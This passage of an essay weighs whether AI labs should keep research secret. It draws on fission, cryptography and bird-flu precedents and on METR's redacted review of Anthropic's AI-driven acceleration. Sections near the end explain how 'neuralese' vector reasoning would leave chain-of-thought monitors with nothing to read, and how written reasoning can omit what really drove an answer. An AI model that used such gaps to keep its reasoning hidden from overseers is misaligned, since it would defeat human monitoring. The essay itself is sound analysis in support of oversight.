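If r is 0.1 and three ideas are missing, a group of ten has a 98% chance of finding all three in five years, while one person working alone has a 6% chance. If two of the ideas are public, the chances rise to 99% and 39%. Openness cuts the group's advantage from 16-fold to 2.5-fold. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out compute, which the lone researcher would also lack.

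He sees possible benefits as well as harms in concentration. A few leading developers might find it easier to agree on limits, while a world with many might be unable to stop one of them from releasing, for example, an engineered microbe. He also distinguishes a single global authority, which could represent many people, from a small group that takes control for itself. But secrecy makes both outcomes more likely, and a laboratory that withholds a method can't ensure that the world gets a representative authority.

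OpenAI's public statements show some of this tension. In its 2018 charter, the company said it expected to publish less over time, but also promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". In the 2026 principles, Altman warns that a handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence. He proposes giving as many people as possible access to AI products, but does not discuss publishing research. Access to a product helps people use AI, but gives them little power over the company that makes it.

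### When safety research makes AI more capable

The obvious compromise is to publish safety research and withhold capability research, although the two are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI expected to do something like this in its charter, and Anthropic has largely taken that approach.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT, is the best-known example. Anthropic acknowledges the long debate over whether RLHF was "really" safety research, and insists that it was. Later safety work depended on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps judge answers by written principles. But RLHF also made language models much easier to sell, and probably shortened the time available for other safety research.

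RLHF's commercial value also helped it spread as a safety technique. Every major company adopted it because it improved their products, and a safety technique does little good if only the most careful developer uses it. Anthropic argues that such examples may encourage other developers to invest in safety. If researchers withheld every safety method that makes AI more useful, they would withhold the ones that careless developers are most likely to adopt.

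Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, can help people design better networks, though it seems safer to publish because it doesn't directly improve a model. In December 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and Buffalo took the copying ability that Anthropic had found in attention heads and used it as a test when they designed H3, a state-space alternative to the transformer. Earlier state-space models did badly on the test, so the researchers built a layer to correct this.

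The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, tried to address this problem by making secrecy its default. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), by its director, Nate Soares, announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation but does not speed it up, so a safety discovery of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory can't classify pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's work might turn out like either, and that finding out which could take many years.

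Some of MIRI's other reasons had little to do with danger. Soares thought its half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders and would take time to write up. Researchers also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to worry about the consequences of every idea. Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who shared MIRI's concerns. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcoming the experiment "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences.

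MIRI's research has not produced much. MIRI said in 2020 that progress had been slow, and it later turned to policy and public outreach. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* approved of the shift, reasoning that if nobody can speed up safety work enough, people have to slow down capability work. Because most of the research remained private, outsiders can't easily tell whether secrecy held it back or the ideas would have failed anyway.

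Conjecture, a London start-up founded to work on AI safety, introduced more detailed rules in July 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into secret, private and public. Any new project that could conceivably improve capabilities is secret by default, so only people on a written list may know about it. Staff must also avoid revealing that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for training networks faster, since this could draw attention to the technique. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

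The policy includes a calculation of why a secret should have few keepers. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them do is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

If 30 people know about an architecture and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that nobody reveals it is 21%. At 90% each, it falls to 4%. Secrecy is harder at a large laboratory, where 1,000 people might know. Even if each of them has a 99.9% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that nobody reveals it is only 37%.

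Conjecture acknowledges that such secrecy can lead people to duplicate work and deprives them of the help they get from asking colleagues questions. It writes in its policy that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food". Ideas of that kind are useful only if people share them. A default of secrecy may suit a small group whose theories nobody else needs yet, but it suits a frontier laboratory less well, because some of the laboratory's safety methods will protect people only if its competitors use them too.

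### "Someone else would publish it"

When researchers publish an advance, other people who choose to use it to train a dangerous model or to skip that model's safety tests bear most of the responsibility for what follows. But most of us also think that people should take some care over harm they can foresee, even when someone else would cause it. "Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translation, and ChatGPT was hardly foreseeable at the time. Someone who discovers a comparable architecture today knows which companies would use it and roughly what for.

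A common reply is that someone else would soon publish the same thing. Altman used similar reasoning in a May 2015 email to Musk, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

The reply that someone else would soon have published the idea anyway is partly right as a claim about consequences. If another group would have published the transformer 18 months later, Google's paper only brought its effects forward by 18 months, though in a close race that might be decisive. The same reasoning applies to the benefits of publishing, since the world loses little if the first discoverer stays silent and someone else soon publishes. A researcher can't consistently claim credit for the good uses of a discovery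 while dismissing the bad ones as inevitable.

The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If several laboratories each publish because they expect the others to, the idea becomes public even if all of them would have preferred to keep it private. Altman's reasoning in 2015 helped create a new competitor for Google, and each new competitor gives the others more reason to believe that AI will arrive whatever they do.

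Philosophers disagree about whether people are excused for doing harm if someone else would otherwise do it. In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who gets a job offer to develop chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener candidate who will do more harm. A utilitarian, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

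The two approaches often lead an AI researcher to different conclusions. Someone who cares only about results should ask how much sooner the idea would spread if published and what people would do with the extra months. Someone who agrees with Williams may refuse to publish a dangerous method even if a rival will publish it next week. But that person should also hesitate to use the method at work, because helping an employer train a dangerous model with it contributes to the danger more directly than publishing it would.

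## When have other sciences kept results secret, and what happened?

Physicists, cryptographers and virologists have kept results secret because they, or their governments, feared what others would do with them. The secrecy lasted from a few months to about 16 years. It was most effective when few groups could do the work and the secret was a specific fact, such as a measurement, and least effective when the secret was a general idea that others were ready to find. A new AI architecture is closer to a general idea than to a measurement.

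### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Each split, called a fission, releases a little energy. If each fission also freed enough neutrons to cause two more, the number of fissions would double every generation, and about 80 generations could split a kilogram of uranium. Physicists therefore needed to know how many neutrons a fission frees.

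Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. He patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that in 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he wanted to make money. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy says there was no good reason in 1934 to think the idea would work.

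Enrico Fermi in New York, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of learning of the discovery of fission, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022). Nobody could have hidden the idea for long, but the measurements were difficult and few laboratories could make them. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming it would happen and preparing for it.

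By mid-March 1939 Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia University had found that each fission releases about two neutrons. As they finished writing up the results, German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, argued for secrecy, and Fermi reluctantly accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the papers. Szilard's group then proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay publishing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting it would work.

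Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues feared losing both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and they expected copies to reach Germany anyway. They had also seen an American press release that seemed to show the news was already out, but it described a different and harmless kind of neutron. Weart found that the Paris and Columbia groups were the only ones doing this kind of experiment, though the French and Fermi both believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem.

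The French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on 22 April 1939. It was too high (the true figure is about 2.5), but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission a week after the paper appeared. Germany might well have started a project without the paper, since Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission there, but it would probably have started later.

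American physicists went on publishing after war broke out in September 1939. The US government left the matter to them, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that they censor themselves as they thought necessary. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay one predicting that a reactor could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on the first step towards making that element. They had not seen the connection with fission.

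Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just persuaded a committee of the National Research Council to address the problem, and he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His reviewers cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the system covered all American fission research, and no government official took part.

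Glenn Seaborg and colleagues submitted their reports on the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941, but the papers stayed secret until the journal published them in April 1946. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), the journal's editor consulted the president of the American Physical Society before publishing them, and the president replied that further delay would only harm research. The authors lost little credit, since Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

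The most valuable secret may have been a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and the two found that carbon absorbs hardly any. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart writes that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

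The secret may have mattered less than that suggests. The historian Mark Walker has argued that the German army learned that purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive. Germany's effort was also far smaller than the American one, which at its peak employed a thousandth of the US population. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, blame the German failure mainly on wrong priorities and poor organisation.

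Secrecy also alerted the Soviet Union. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet nuclear physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. That September, the government ordered uranium research to resume. But the letter alone would probably not have been enough, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers only that a project existed, whereas the spies supplied technical details. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that this intelligence saved the Soviet project about a year.

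Secrecy also held back American scientists. When Britain sent its report to the United States, the official in charge of the American programme filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They learned its contents only after a physicist flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had replied. According to Ord, the Americans had by then spent two years without considering the kind of uranium bomb that would work. If the British had published the report, one official could not have kept it from the scientists who needed it.

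The censorship also outlasted the emergency. Breit's voluntary system gradually became government secrecy, first under civilians and from about 1943 under the army. Wellerstein told Grace that the people who built the system, and even the military planners, expected most of it to end soon after the war. A laboratory that starts withholding papers during a dangerous period may also find it hard to stop.

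### Public-key cryptography

In the early 1970s Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a general method of encryption secret. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had always needed to agree on a secret key beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, argued in an internal report that this was unnecessary. The recipient could publish one key for encrypting messages and keep a different key private for decrypting them. But Ellis did not know how to make such keys.

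Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found a way in an evening in November 1973. His method was nearly the same as the one now called RSA. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and publishes n along with a number e. To send a message m, written as a number, the sender computes

c = mᵉ mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The recipient recovers the message with a private number d:

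m = cᵈ mod n

The recipient picks d so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), which is easy for someone who knows p and q. With p = 3 and q = 11, n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 work. To encrypt the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 31. The recipient then divides 31⁷ by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who sees only n and e has to find the two primes, which is easy for 33 but impractical for a number hundreds of digits long.

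GCHQ classified the work and told the US National Security Agency (NSA), but made little use of it at first because computers were slow. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the same general idea and a way for two strangers to agree on a key. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found RSA by April 1977. Outside researchers had taken almost seven years to reach Ellis's idea independently and about three and a half to reach Cocks's method. GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

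GCHQ took almost four years to answer Ellis's question, although Cocks needed only an evening once he heard it. After Diffie and Hellman published their question, outsiders answered it in about five months. This is only one case, and drafts of the Stanford work had circulated earlier, but it fits the evidence from mice and genes that openness brings in new people.

Nobody deduced the British discovery from GCHQ's silence, because people didn't expect an intelligence agency to publish. The secrecy also did little harm, since few people had networked computers in 1973. If GCHQ had managed to keep the method secret into the 1990s, online shopping and banking would have been much harder to secure.

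The NSA eavesdrops on foreign governments, and it disliked the new openness because those governments could now learn to protect their messages. In July 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned the professional body for electrical engineers that an upcoming conference might break arms export rules. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper, which thousands of people had requested, until its lawyers were satisfied. At the conference Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the students would be harder to defend.

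In 1981 a study group that included academics and the National Security Agency (NSA) recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. George Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The government had put his own patent application under a secrecy order for several weeks in 1978. Asking researchers not to publish didn't always keep their work secret. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but someone who had a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

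By 1974, IBM's researchers knew of a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and made the cipher that became the US standard more resistant to it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the technique secret, and academics did not publish it until 1990, about 16 years later. There were few academic cryptographers in the 1970s, and they could learn little from the finished cipher about what its designers knew.

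### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. Both groups had received money from the US government.

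That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had never made such a request before and could not enforce it. The journals agreed to wait while the government looked for a way to give the full methods to scientists who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause eventually lasted a year.

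In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board reviewed revised versions in March and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die of it. The board also heard that the results could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and officials had found no workable way to share the methods with selected scientists. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted Fouchier an export licence.

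*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides a decision about release into content, timing and distribution. The board tried to limit the content released to the public and the distribution of the rest, but in the end it changed only the timing, delaying publication by about six months. The delay did not keep the basic finding secret, because Fouchier had already described it at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

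Nobody is known to have misused either paper. This does not prove that publication was safe, because even an unlikely disaster can be worth preventing. The delay and the pause held up research that might have helped with surveillance and vaccines. The dispute also led the US government to require earlier reviews of some risky experiments, so that officials would not first learn of a danger from a finished paper. AI laboratories face a similar choice about how early to review their research.

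### Attackers and defenders

Computer security researchers are often sceptical of secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures everything but the key. Public-key cryptography meets this standard, since anyone can read how RSA works. Security specialists call the opposite approach, which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works, "security by obscurity".

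Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) acknowledge in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that hiding a design makes an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and stops outsiders from finding flaws. Researchers who find a flaw in software now usually tell the maker privately, wait for a fix and then publish.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against applying lessons from computer security directly to AI. Both sides had done so in the argument over GPT-2. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics replied that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. One of two students who reproduced GPT-2 pointed out that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

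Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. For attackers, they consider two main factors:

- **Counterfactual possession**, or whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves or hear of it from other attackers.
- **Capacity to absorb and apply it.** Attackers have to notice the research, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. Research on defence can also help them, for example when a published detector shows them what to avoid.

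Both factors also apply to defenders, who gain little from a warning about something they already know. Whether defenders can turn the knowledge into protection also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

A simple calculation shows how the factors interact. Let s be the share of attackers who would have the knowledge without publication, c the share who could use it after publication, and u the share of targets still exposed once defenders have responded. Suppose that without publication the defenders do nothing, so every target stays exposed. Harm is then proportional to s without publication and to c × u with it, so publication improves security if

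c × u < s

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Knowledge | s | c | u | Harm without publication | Harm with publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A software flaw with an easy repair | 30% | 90% | 10% | 30 | 9 |
| A flaw in a common type of lock | 30% | 90% | 95% | 30 | 86 |
| A weapon that is hard to build and has no defence | 5% | 10% | 100% | 5 | 10 |

Software flaws are well suited to disclosure because attackers often find them independently, a programmer can usually write a complete fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete solution was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing the design of a machine for enriching uranium would not help anyone defend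 against nuclear weapons, because there is hardly any defence to improve.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI will often be harder to fix than a software flaw, because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. An automatic detector might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it might mean monitoring private calls. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which could have made the discovery themselves and so gain less from its publication.

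They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue from examples and do not count cases, so their analysis supports judging each kind of research separately more than it supports a general rule of secrecy. It also leaves out the benefits of publishing other than security, which could outweigh a loss of security.

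### Applying the factors to a general-purpose architecture

Some of these factors apply well to AI architectures. Shevlane and Dafoe write that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are able enough to use a discovery but not to make it. For a new architecture, this zone contains companies and governments that can pay for large training runs but lack the best researchers. It excludes a lone criminal, who could not use the design, and a leading rival that would soon find it independently. Publishing code extends the zone to less skilled users, and publishing weights extends it to people who could not afford to train the model.

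| Factor | Software flaw | New general-purpose architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often | Leading rivals probably would within a year or two; others much later |
| Can they use it? | Often at once, with ready-made code | Only with data, skilled engineers and a great deal of compute |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Not always | Large technology companies might |
| Who would look for a solution? | The software's maker and outside specialists | Nobody can say until a harmful use appears |
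| Does a solution exist? | Usually | Unknown, and different for each use |
| How easily would it spread? | Through automatic updates | From a change on one website to a change in how people live |

The framework fits the cases in the lower half of the table badly. Nobody could have estimated u in the calculation above for the transformer in June 2017, because there was no attack yet to defend against. The transformer later helped people write both spam and spam filters. Who counts as an "attacker" or a "defender" depends on the use. With public-key cryptography it also depends on one's point of view, since a method that protected bank customers made the NSA's work harder.

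Shevlane and Dafoe's partial answer is to assess the whole line of research that a paper contributes to. Critics had said that GPT-2 posed little danger because its output was hard to steer, but other researchers soon began to fix that. By this standard, Google in 2017 should have considered all the systems that might follow from better processing of text. A careful reviewer might have foreseen convincing machine-written propaganda, though probably not programs that write software. This advice helps less with more general designs, because the line of research grows to include most of AI. The reviewer then has to judge whether better AI as a whole helps attackers or defenders, and can't determine that from a paper on translation.

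They also advise researchers to ignore the chance that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. This advice works better for architectures. It stops each laboratory from using the others as an excuse to publish, although the possibility that a rival would discover the design and use it privately still matters.

The framework mainly covers deliberate misuse and leaves out effects such as military instability. It therefore can't settle whether publishing an architecture would intensify racing or leave too little time for safety research, which are the stronger ethical reasons for withholding it. Shevlane and Dafoe do suggest extending the framework to accidents, where the remedy may be to repair the technology before releasing it. A laboratory whose new design reasoned in vectors instead of words, as Coconut does, would know about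 the danger of unmonitored reasoning before anyone used the design. It could delay the paper until it had built a way to monitor that reasoning.

### What carries over to AI

Perhaps a dozen companies can train a frontier model, so in principle they could agree to keep a method among themselves, as Szilard wanted physicists to do. But thousands of researchers can think of a new architecture and test it on a small scale, and any of them could publish it. In early 1939, few groups could study fission even on a small scale, and Joliot-Curie's refusal was still enough to defeat Szilard's plan. Joliot-Curie was also wrong about the competition. A laboratory that assumes, as he did, that its rivals are about to publish should check, since it may be one of only two groups working on the problem.

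A delay also has to give someone time to do something useful. A month is often enough to repair a software flaw, but six months was not enough to develop general protection against an airborne flu. A general-purpose architecture has no single repair to wait for. Its inventors would have a better case for delay if they could name a specific task, such as building a monitor or testing a large model, and when they expected to finish it.

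Secrecy worked best for facts that people needed for one purpose. Withholding the carbon measurement did little harm to the rest of science, because the measurement mattered mainly to people building reactors. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, told President Truman in 1945 that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in the details of its construction and manufacture, and that the underlying science could not be kept from the Russians without also keeping it from most American scientists. A few months later, physicists outside the bomb project submitted a book on its physics to a publisher. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, quotes them as saying that any physicist could have worked out the book's contents from an official report and recent papers. In AI, the training recipe is closer to Bush's manufacturing details, and the architecture is closer to the science. Hiding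 the recipe for a large model may therefore slow a rival while harming other researchers less than hiding the architecture would, although a rival with enough engineers can develop its own recipe.

Whether silence gives a secret away depends on how much people published before. If papers appear at random at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of seeing none for t months is

e^(−λt)

If Flyorov was used to seeing four American papers on fission a month, the chance of seeing none in three months would have been e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000, so he could be confident that someone had stopped them. If an AI laboratory publishes one important architecture paper a year, the chance of none in any six months is 61%, so rivals learn almost nothing from the gap. The leading US laboratories now publish so little about their best models that one more missing paper would hardly be noticed. A product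 that was suddenly much cheaper or faster than its competitors would attract far more attention.

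## What does secrecy cost those who oversee AI companies?

When a laboratory stops publishing its methods, it hides them from regulators and independent researchers as well as from competitors. Regulators and researchers want to know how fast AI is advancing and whether companies can control what they build, but the facts they need are often ones a rival could use. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic opened its internal records to outside evaluators, then removed most of their best evidence from the published report because competitors could use it.

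### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The non-profit METR evaluates frontier models and studies how far AI could automate AI research. If each model helps to build the next, progress could keep accelerating and leave less time for oversight at each step. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI.

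Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and some fifteen interviews. METR took no payment. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

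METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. Progress that used to take two years would take 22 months at 1.1 times the old speed, 13 months at 1.9 times and 8 months at 2.9 times. A government deciding how urgently to act would want to know which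 figure is right.

METR had other evidence to help it choose, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information and let METR disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

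Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because after GPT-3 and o1, rivals benefited just from learning that something worked, and a precise estimate of how much one kind of training had improved could help them decide where to use their compute. Anyone who thinks withholding methods can give safety research more time should accept some redactions of this kind, since an evaluation that sped up every laboratory would partly defeat its purpose. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly by saying the details were commercially sensitive. An outsider can't tell which redactions Anthropic would have made for safety alone.

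### What readers could not check

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. AI's share matters because acceleration caused by AI might compound, while acceleration from a burst of hiring would not. METR called its guess very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with each other about the share.

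Readers also have to trust METR on whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding Anthropic back, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The public got little of the strongest data, but it can see the results of informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In those polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

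METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the review midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Before the assessment, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump in 2026 and otherwise kept to its old pace. The scores of unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more in a document published six weeks earlier. Careful outsiders could therefore have learned the direction of the change,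 but not its size.

Anthropic had also described the change less fully in public than in private. In August its public risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is below two, but most readers of the public report would have imagined a lower number. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought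 they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Outside reviewers can catch plain mistakes too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report using non-public material. It found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small to show much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

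### Who decides what evaluators publish?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that companies should not edit outside evaluators' main findings before publication, and OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. Reuters reported on 13 October that, until at least 5 October, both companies had still sought strict control over publication. According to Stan, Reuters's sources were two people who knew about the talks. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

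The companies worried most that evaluators working inside a laboratory might carry its secrets to a rival. Two of the precautions discussed were having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from evaluating two laboratories at once. These would protect secrets without giving a company power over the conclusions. A right to approve the report, however, would also let the company remove findings that are merely embarrassing. This is a realistic concern, since DeepMind reportedly held back papers that made Gemini look bad.

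Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that for now it has to approve reports by firms new to its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that the cuts were large. METR had the same right at Anthropic, which is how the public knows that most of the best evidence is missing. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to disclose large cuts.

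### Does the model reason in words?

Most secret architectural details probably matter little to overseers, but some determine whether people can monitor a model at all. For a May 2026 report on frontier risks, METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether their models could think in "neuralese", internal vectors that people cannot read. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) reports that all four said they did not use such architectures. Ajeya Cotra works at METR and helped run the project.

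An ordinary transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than there are layers, the model has to write down intermediate results as tokens and read them back, and a monitor can read them too. A design like Coconut, which feeds a vector back into the network instead, lets the model continue for as long as it likes without writing anything. The vector can also carry much more information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most

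log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits

while a vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Written reasoning can still mislead, because a model may leave out what really influenced its answer, but it gives the monitor something to work with.

A company loses almost nothing by answering "no" to METR's question, since rivals learn only that it uses the usual kind of design, but a "yes" would show them that the unusual kind works well enough to be worth building. Companies therefore have the strongest commercial reason to hide the answer when it is "yes", which is when outsiders most need to know it. Now that four companies have answered, though, a refusal next time would look suspicious.

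Cotra describes how little METR could learn from such questions. Each one needed an obvious connection to the risk of AI acting against its developers' wishes, so METR could ask about neuralese but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Because the companies could redact information, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all of it for several months. New considerations came up when they could talk to more of their peers. If a company had adopted a dangerous design that nobody at METR had thought of, the questionnaire would probably not have revealed it.

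### Publishing all research

There are three main ways to give outsiders more information, and they differ mostly in how much they give competitors.

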